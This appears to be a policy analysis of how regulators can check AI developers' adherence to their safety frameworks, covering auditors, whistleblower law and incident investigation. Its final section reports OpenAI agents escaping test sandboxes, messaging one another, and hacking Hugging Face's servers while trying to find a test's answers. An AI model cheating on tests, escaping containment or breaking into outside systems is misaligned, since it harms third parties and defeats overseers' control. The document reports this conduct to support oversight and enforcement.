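| Embedded assessors | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Broad, employee-like access for risk assessments | A separate agreed scope for each group |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can't veto them | Each group publishes independently |
| Company's control over the text | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

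Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

The breadth of assessors' access matters more for judging adherence than the number of assessors. A group that has agreed to study only a model's inner workings, for example, may never see the minutes of the committee that approved the release. OpenAI's right to request delays could also matter, because a report that arrives two months after a release is too late to prevent a breach, even if it can still prove that one occurred.

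Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026) quotes that promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* but rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of them.

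The most serious problem is that the developer can revoke access. Anthropic could end METR's access without breaking any statute, whereas a bank can't remove its examiner. A developer that wants people to trust such an arrangement could write it into its SB 53 framework. Withdrawing access would then be a breach unless the developer also changed the framework, which it would have to justify publicly.

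Auditors' social ties are also a weakness. Neither state's law directly addresses friendships, although AB 1405 bars any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's objectivity. But the people who understand frontier models best have often worked together, and a strict rule against such ties might leave only auditors who don't know what to look for.

### What METR has published

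METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest thing to a public finding on adherence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and extensive unpublished data. The assessors agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

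METR's disagreement bears on adherence, though it isn't a finding that Anthropic broke a promise. A framework's stricter duties may depend on the company's own decision about a threshold, and an outsider with access to the company's data can question that decision in ways a reader of the published report can't. The disagreement is also some evidence that METR's ties to Anthropic haven't silenced it, though one mildly unwelcome finding doesn't prove much.

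A larger problem arises with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

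METR did secure the important right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which an enforcer could use almost as a list of what to subpoena. Anthropic's own policy proposal of June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces, would require evaluators to comment on whether a developer's redactions were appropriate and material. Illinois should require the same of its auditors, but currently doesn't.

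### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

Illinois lets each developer pick its auditor, negotiate the fee and decide whether to hire the same firm again. Auditors therefore know that they may lose the next year's work after a harsh report, even if nothing in the contract makes rehiring depend on the findings.

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 industrial plants that had to submit pollution audits. Roughly half stayed under the usual system, in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

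- they assigned the auditors at random;
- they paid a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent other technicians to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded to the more honest audits by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

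The AI laws adopt none of the four measures. Illinois and SB 813 forbid paying auditors based on the result, which is useful, but a developer can still replace an auditor it dislikes. AB 1405 lets the state investigate an auditor after a complaint. This is much weaker than random re-checking, because a company that received a lenient audit won't complain about it. Registering auditors is no substitute either, since Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval to work.

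Many questions about adherence have answers as definite as a pollution reading, such as whether anyone tested a filter before a model's release. These answers can be re-checked, just as a technician can return to a factory and measure the smoke again. Even a small random sample of the records an auditor had passed would probably expose an auditor who had missed a widespread gap. Re-checking is less conclusive on whether a model crossed a threshold, because two experts can honestly disagree.

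Random assignment would be harder, because there may be only three or four qualified firms, but it would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient one. Illinois could manage a central fund fairly easily, since the act already charges large developers for its administration. The legislature would have to amend the audit clause, which requires the developer to retain the auditor. Until it does, the state could re-check a sample of each auditor's work and publish how often the two results differed.

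### Scarce auditors and paper audits

The shortage of auditors may be the harder problem to fix. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to limit the pool of eligible auditors considerably at first, because traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. In 2025, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, raised a similar objection to California's bill, calling AI auditing immature and short of standards and resources.

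Embedded assessment may further shrink the pool of available auditors. If a developer uses METR's assessment to help decide whether a model is safe to release, METR would be a poor choice to audit that decision process, and AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work might disqualify it. Developers have already engaged several of the groups that know their models best, so an enforcer should want some capable firms to stay out of embedded assessment and remain available as auditors.

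Even a competent and honest auditor can end up checking little more than documents, as BP's auditors did. An auditor of an AI company could make the same mistake under the Illinois act by reading the organisation chart, confirming that a senior officer is responsible for safety and describing the internal controls as strong. The law firm Cooley describes the act as part of a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their processes are "actually operating as intended", but whether an audit shows this depends on what the auditor examines.

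An enforcer should read the methods section of the auditor's report first, because it shows how much weight a finding of substantial compliance deserves. The finding is good evidence if the auditor picked releases at random, traced each commitment through the logs and questioned the testers separately, but it adds little evidence beyond the policies themselves if the auditor only reviewed those policies and interviewed managers. The developer might redact the details, but would find it hard to justify hiding whether the auditor had opened any test logs.

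Cooley also warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. For enforcers, that guidance is much of an audit's purpose. But a company that fears guiding regulators to its problems may press its auditor for milder wording, or have its lawyers investigate the worst problems separately to try to keep the results secret.

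The act also doesn't oblige the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations, so managers could leave them unresolved, as managers did at Texas City. A second-year audit should therefore begin with the first year's recommendations, and the auditor should check the repairs in the logs rather than take the company's word for them.

Auditors and assessors depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 in a dispute that partly concerned communication with METR. Their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell an assessor that a test didn't happen.

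## Protecting and using reports from employees

Employees can tell an enforcer things that no log or audit report contains. A tester may know that a colleague suggested a promising attack on a filter and that a manager said there wasn't time to try it. Someone at a safety committee meeting may know that the members wanted to delay a release and an executive overruled them, even if the minutes record only the final decision. Employees can also speak up before the release, while the company can still run the missing test.

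Employees risk a lot by speaking up. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI had dropped that practice a few months earlier, after public criticism. An enforcer who wants reports from employees needs a law that protects those employees and an office they trust.

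### How a skipped test becomes a protected subject

SB 53's employee protections are in section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code. A frontier developer may not use a policy or contract to prevent a covered employee from making a protected disclosure to the right recipient, or retaliate against an employee who makes one. The protections cover disclosures of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, and of any violation of the chapter that contains SB 53's duties on frameworks, transparency reports, incidents and false statements.

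The second subject matters more for adherence. That chapter requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, so skipping a promised test violates the chapter, and the act protects an employee who reports it. In the invented example, a tester who knew that nobody had tested the filter installed on 11 May could report the breach without estimating how many people the model might kill. The tester needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation, so an employee who makes a reasonable mistake is still protected.

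The law protects covered employees who report a breach, even if no one has been hurt and they don't predict a catastrophe. The San Francisco Public Press, however, wrote that employees have protection only if a safety problem has already caused injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of the group Oakland Privacy told the paper that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". That criticism has force when an employee reports a danger that breaks no rule, because the danger has to meet the act's high threshold for catastrophic risk. The incidents that involve injury or death help define which employees are covered, but they don't limit what those employees may report.

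Employees' protection depends on the wording of the framework. If a company promises only to "consider" testing, an employee who reports that it released a model without testing it may not be reporting a violation. Vague frameworks therefore leave employees with less protection and the Attorney General with less to enforce.

### Covered employees and everyone else

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", but it is unclear how far this extends. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it could mean only specialists in catastrophic risk or, on a broad reading, anyone with some responsibility for information security. The Labor Code gives the broad reading some support, because its list of incidents includes theft of model weights even when it causes only a loss of property. An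 engineer deciding whether to report a problem would have to guess which reading a court will choose.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the definition unprecedented and expects it to make lawsuits long and expensive. The best reply is that SB 53 leaves intact California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law. A breach of the framework is now such a violation.

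| | SB 53 (section 1107.1) | General law (section 1102.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees | All employees |
| What they may report | A violation of SB 53's frontier AI chapter, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A violation of law, including SB 53 |
| Whom they may tell | The Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
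| Contractors | Not included | Not included |
| The press | No express protection | No express protection |

The narrow definition of covered employees hinders adherence less than its critics suggest. A product engineer who sees a manager release a model without its required review can report that under the general law. The engineer would be worse off if the company followed its framework exactly and the model still looked dangerous, because only covered employees can rely on SB 53 to report that.

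Neither section protects contractors. Early drafts of SB 53 included them, but lawmakers removed them in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). This is a serious gap because AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models and evaluate their safety. If contractors tested the filter, neither section would protect the people who knew most about the breach. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument.

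Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the act, defended the narrower protection, telling the San Francisco Public Press that more people might use the protection unfairly if too many had access to it, and that the companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument against protecting every leak to a newspaper, but a much weaker one against protecting a contractor who reports a breach confidentially to the Attorney General, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the public records law and the legislature could have exempted contractors' reports too.

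The lack of a protected route to the press is easier to defend if the official route works. But if the Attorney General's office ignores a report, an employee who goes public has no express protection, even in an emergency. The act also lets covered employees report to "a federal authority" without defining the term, and both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress.

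### The internal channel

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company. The employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information indicates a violation or a catastrophic danger. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in a report.

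An enforcer can use these quarterly reports to show what the leadership knew. If a tester reported in February that staff were skipping tests, and the directors received the report in March, they can't plausibly claim in June that nobody told them. An enforcer could also subpoena the channel's records and check how long each complaint stayed open, as OSHA inspectors did with overdue repair orders at refineries.

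Employees have some reasons to be wary of the channel. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which may be easy if only four people knew about the problem. The channel may also be run by the company's lawyers, who work for the company and not the employee. The Institute for Law & AI found that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and fires them.

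### When a company retaliates

A dismissed employee can sue the company, even though only the Attorney General can sue over the breach of the framework itself. SB 53's burden of proof favours the employee. Suppose a tester reports a skipped test in May and the company fires the tester in June. The tester must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, but need not show that it was the main reason. The company must then meet a considerably higher standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the tester anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

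The tester can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could restore the tester's job while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. When deciding on a temporary order, it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. Quick relief matters because a lawsuit might take years, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The company can still discipline the tester for unrelated conduct.

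Courts can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins in court. It is less clear whether the employee can also recover damages. Luskin notes that the act doesn't mention back pay or compensatory damages, while the Institute for Law & AI says existing Labor Code remedies include damages. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a large developer.

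Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either through workplace notices or an annual written notice that each employee acknowledges. An enforcer can check whether a company has done this in an hour. The acknowledgements also show which employees the company considers covered, and this would be useful evidence if it later argued that a dismissed employee was not covered.

### The OpenAI dismissals

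On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

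Korbak said OpenAI stated orally that its reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking information to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to the letter, Balesni checked with managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the letter also describes the company's policies during the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time".

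Wang gave a different account. She said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, but that the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and denied that the company had retaliated. OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies or the information involved. A company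 can have good reasons to keep personnel files private, but without those details outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Whichever side is right, the dispute exposes a gap in SB 53. Developers are inviting outside assessors to ask staff frank questions, but the staff have no express protection when they answer. An outside evaluator such as METR is not among the recipients listed in California's section 1107.1 or section 1102.5. If an employee tells only METR that the company skipped a test, the company could fire the employee for it without breaching either section. A confidentiality agreement can't lawfully stop a covered employee from reporting a breach to the Attorney General, but neither section prevents it from restricting what the employee tells METR.

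For now, an employee who tells an assessor about a breach should also tell a manager or the Attorney General, because the law does protect reports to them. If the company then fired the employee and a court found that the protected report had contributed to the firing, the company would have to prove its independent reasons, and a general reference to a "breach of trust" would not be enough.

There are two fairly simple ways to close the gap. The legislature could add auditors and assessors to the list of recipients. A developer could also promise in its framework that staff may answer a named assessor's questions without punishment, and SB 53 would make the promise binding. The developer could still protect its secrets, as long as it specified in writing beforehand which material staff may not share.

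The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That hasn't happened, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. But these agreements won't help much if staff have concluded that talking to assessors is dangerous. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

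### Illinois, New York, the EU and Congress

Illinois largely copied California. Its act protects covered employees who report a violation or a catastrophic danger, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, and lets employees use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act disclaims any private right to sue, so a dismissed employee may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protections also begin a year before the framework duty, so skipping a promised test during 2027 won't by itself violate the act.

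New York added no special protection for AI workers because its existing labour law is already broader. That law covers contractors as well as employees. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. A contractor who tests models in New York therefore has more protection for reporting dangers than one who does the same job in San Francisco.

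In November 2025, the EU AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through the tool without learning who they are. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation through their work. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. As written, it is the strongest of these laws, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California, where it may be of little use to them.

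In Congress, Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin, the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum level of deaths or damage. It would also void agreements that force employees into private arbitration. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

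### Evidence from other fields

Corporate fraud provides better evidence about employee reporting than AI does, because investigators have uncovered many more cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 percent of them to light, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 82 percent of the cases where the employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their job significantly changed.

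Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can claim 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, and these rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. This comparison isn't an experiment, and health-care fraud may be easier for staff to notice, but the difference is large.

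The SEC has run its own reward program since 2011. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. In its 2023 financial year it received more than 18,000 tips and paid nearly $600 million to 68 people. Most of those payments were for tips from earlier years, so the figures don't give a success rate, but they suggest that a regulator has to sort through many reports to find the valuable ones.

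SB 53 offers employees no reward for reporting, and copying the SEC's formula would achieve little. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never exceed the SEC's $1 million threshold for awards. Even without that threshold, a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000, which is small compared with the equity a senior AI researcher might lose. A state that wanted to pay for reports would need larger penalties or a separate fund.

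Legal protection against retaliation has a poor record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees who report corporate fraud a favourable burden of proof, much like SB 53's. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined the first three years of decisions and found that only 3.6 percent of employees won at the first stage, which OSHA decides. Many lost on preliminary legal questions, such as whether the law covered them or the subject they had reported, so the burden of proof never helped them. SB 53 could face the same problem because its definition of "covered employee" is unclear. California's Attorney General could reduce the risk by publishing a broad interpretation of the term before the first case, although a court wouldn't have to follow it.

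### What to do when a report arrives

If a tester calls the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline to report that the company released a model with an untested filter, the office must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review. But SB 53 allows the office to pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before it does so, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Because that list doesn't include risks to the employee, the office should adopt its own rule of removing names and identifying details before it forwards anything.

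The caller's story may identify them even without a name. The office should ask how many people knew about the filter and whether the caller has already complained inside the company. If only three people knew, a demand for records about that filter would make the caller easy to identify. A request for every filter change across the last four releases would produce the evidence without revealing the tip. If the office already checks every large developer once a year, it can include this request in the routine check.

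The office should also tell the caller not to open files they have no permission to see. Taking documents could give the company a separate reason to fire the caller, and Wang's case shows that even authorised access can be disputed. The caller is safer describing where the evidence is, such as the name of the test system and the date of the last run, and letting the office subpoena it.

The office needs to preserve evidence quickly, because the company may routinely delete its raw logs. It can send the company a letter asking it to keep all testing and release records for a given period, again worded broadly enough to hide the source. It should also record the date of the employee's report and keep any messages the employee provides. If the company later fires the employee, the dates of the report and messages will matter in the retaliation case.

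The office then has to separate what the caller saw from what the caller heard or guessed. "I ran the last test on 7 May" is direct evidence, while "They never test anything" is a lead to investigate. An honest employee can also be wrong, for example because another team tested the filter without telling anyone. The office should check each claim against the change records and test logs, and interview other staff without revealing what prompted the questions.

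The office should decide whether to open a case based on the framework that applied on the day of the reported conduct. It should identify the commitment that the company may have broken, check whether the records support the report, and ask whether the failure could have affected a decision about the model. The office might send only a letter if a committee filed its minutes late, but it should investigate if a company left a filter on a dangerous model untested. If the danger looks imminent, the office should alert the responsible safety agency immediately, without waiting to prove a breach.

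Reports that describe a danger but no violation of the law are the hardest to handle. SB 53 invites covered employees to make them, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases. The office could pass the warning to an agency that can act, or check whether the company's public statements about the risk were misleading. It should tell the employee what it has decided, since someone who hears nothing for six months may give up or go to the press without protection.

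From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised totals of the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed, in an annual report to the legislature and the governor. A low number could mean that companies are following their frameworks, or that employees don't know about the channel or don't trust it. The office could make the figures more useful by adding how many reports led to a demand for records, how many it could corroborate and how long it took to reply. Because there are so few large developers, the office would have to leave out any detail that could reveal which company or small team a report came from.

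## Investigating adherence after an incident

Sometimes an enforcer first hears of a problem after a model has done something dangerous. The incident gives the enforcer a particular model, date and failure to examine. The developer may still have followed its safety framework, though people will be tempted to assume it didn't.

### What developers must report, and how quickly

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) lists four kinds:

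1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

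Only the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, can be reportable when nobody has been harmed. Even then, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it. SB 53 therefore wouldn't require a company to report the theft of its most dangerous model's weights unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. Lawmakers amended the bill to narrow some of the categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

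California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours for an ordinary incident when their laws take effect in January 2027. A report written within three days will probably contain more mistakes, but it gives the state a better chance of securing records before the company overwrites them.

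### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models ran in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes and worked as agents, carrying out long tasks without step-by-step human direction. They escaped the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the fullest public timeline.

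| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent in a training run gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | An internal team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents' activity causes an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected system, but agents regain internet access |
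| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses a break-in |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents' activity, which they connect to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

An unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion. The agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

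The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions, according to a letter the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent to OpenAI on behalf of several states. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports.

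### Why the reporting duty didn't apply

The state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been physically injured, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion, so the first three kinds of incident were easy to rule out.

The fourth is harder. The act excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking. Some of the earlier escapes also happened in training runs, which weren't evaluations at all. Still, exploiting a software flaw isn't obviously a "deceptive technique", and a court might doubt that the episode demonstrated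 a materially increased risk of a catastrophe as the act defines it. The state's conclusion is defensible, but the exclusion for evaluations is probably not the best reason for it.

A broader definition might not have helped much without better detection. If the law had covered harmless escapes and the reporting period had started on 5 July, when OpenAI opened its first security incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents ran commands at Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July. However, OpenAI says it hadn't yet understood that the outage involved a wider failure of containment, so it wouldn't have known that it had an escape to report.

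State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was still strong but that the work wasn't finished. KQED also asked how many similar escapes companies had never mentioned. California has since learned part of the answer by investigating. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

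### A reportable incident and a breach are different things

The duty to follow a framework doesn't depend on anyone being hurt. Headlines about the law failing to cover the hack were right about the duty to report, but they could easily mislead readers about the duty to follow a framework. A framework must cover ten matters, including internal use. If OpenAI departed from its framework on internal use, it broke the law even though it had no incident to report.

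Suppose a developer promises in its framework that staff will monitor every internal test of a model with dangerous hacking abilities. If an engineer turns off the monitor for one test and the model does nothing unusual, the developer has breached its framework but has no incident to report. If staff do everything the framework requires and the model still escapes and causes an injury, the developer must report the incident even though it followed its framework.

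The published investigations mostly address matters other than adherence. OpenAI's technical report explains how the agents got out, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, examined why the models misbehaved. OpenAI's summary of the findings explains what went wrong but does not compare the company's conduct with each clause of its framework under SB 53.

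### California's investigation and lawsuit

In early September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into OpenAI. He had cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 in return for a binding agreement on security. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico. Bonta could therefore check whether OpenAI had kept these commitments without relying on SB 53.

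The state served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The state alleges that OpenAI "continues to stonewall" and has supplied only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

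On 16 November the state sued in San Francisco. The front page of its complaint cites public nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, but not SB 53. The state wants civil penalties and a court order to stop the alleged conduct.

The state comes very close to alleging that OpenAI violated its framework when it says the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain its models. It also says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. An enforcer can prove deception by comparing those promises with what staff did, without first deciding which sentences of a framework are binding. That may be an easier case to win, but winning it wouldn't necessarily establish whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

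*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also said the company had engaged constructively with the state. The claim about being singled out is relevant to whether the state is treating companies evenly, but it doesn't answer the allegation, because other companies' failures can't show that OpenAI kept its own promises.

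The suit is a few weeks old and its allegations remain unproved. If it continues, the state may obtain logs and testimony through the court that it couldn't get by subpoena. These could also show whether OpenAI followed its framework.

### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

The EU AI Office is examining OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic over a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. These inquiries are separate from the routine information requests the office sent to providers in August. According to Stanciuc, the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies on 6 December. It has not announced any finding of a breach.

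The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to such incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the inquiry raises this question. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's authority. The Act does exclude research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was for internal research only.

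One good reply is that the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use. That requirement would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. Another good reply is that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although a company whose agents escaped from a sandbox would say it never meant to test them on the outside world.

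Whether the exemption applies may depend as much on the facts as on its wording. OpenAI says that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the intrusion, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private data. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market by then, the office could argue that the exemption didn't cover their part. The office would still have to address the timing, since the duties already applied in July but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

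If the lawyers are right, the EU may be unable to penalise a developer whose model escapes from a test, although SB 53 could cover the same escape through a framework's provisions on internal use. This would be odd, given how much stronger the EU's powers are on paper.

### Fixing the framework version and securing the records

An investigator should first establish which framework was in force on each relevant day. OpenAI's framework may have changed during the period under investigation. The first disallowed internet access that OpenAI lists was on 26 May, and the company published its current framework under SB 53 on 28 May. Because SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework, the new text might have taken effect before it was published. The investigator would therefore need the approval records, and might have to judge the company's conduct in May and July against different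 documents.

The company's public explanations can change too, so the investigator should save dated copies. In a subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) defined the intrusion by citing OpenAI's blog post "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026", and specified the version of Hugging Face's report in the same way. This stops later edits from changing what the subpoena covers.

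The investigator must also secure the logs quickly, because fixing a security problem can destroy evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it wiped the agents' first message board as a side effect. The repair was reasonable, since the staff didn't know how important the messages were, but it shows why a company should copy a compromised system before cleaning it and why an enforcer should send a preservation letter the day it learns of an incident.

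The letter should also cover earlier events. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports that in August a group of states demanded that OpenAI preserve the notes its agents had left and the records of its response and of any earlier break-ins. If OpenAI kept only the July records, nobody could establish what its staff knew in May.

The original records also help when accounts conflict. OpenAI says its own security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The alert and the first messages between the two companies should show which company informed the other.

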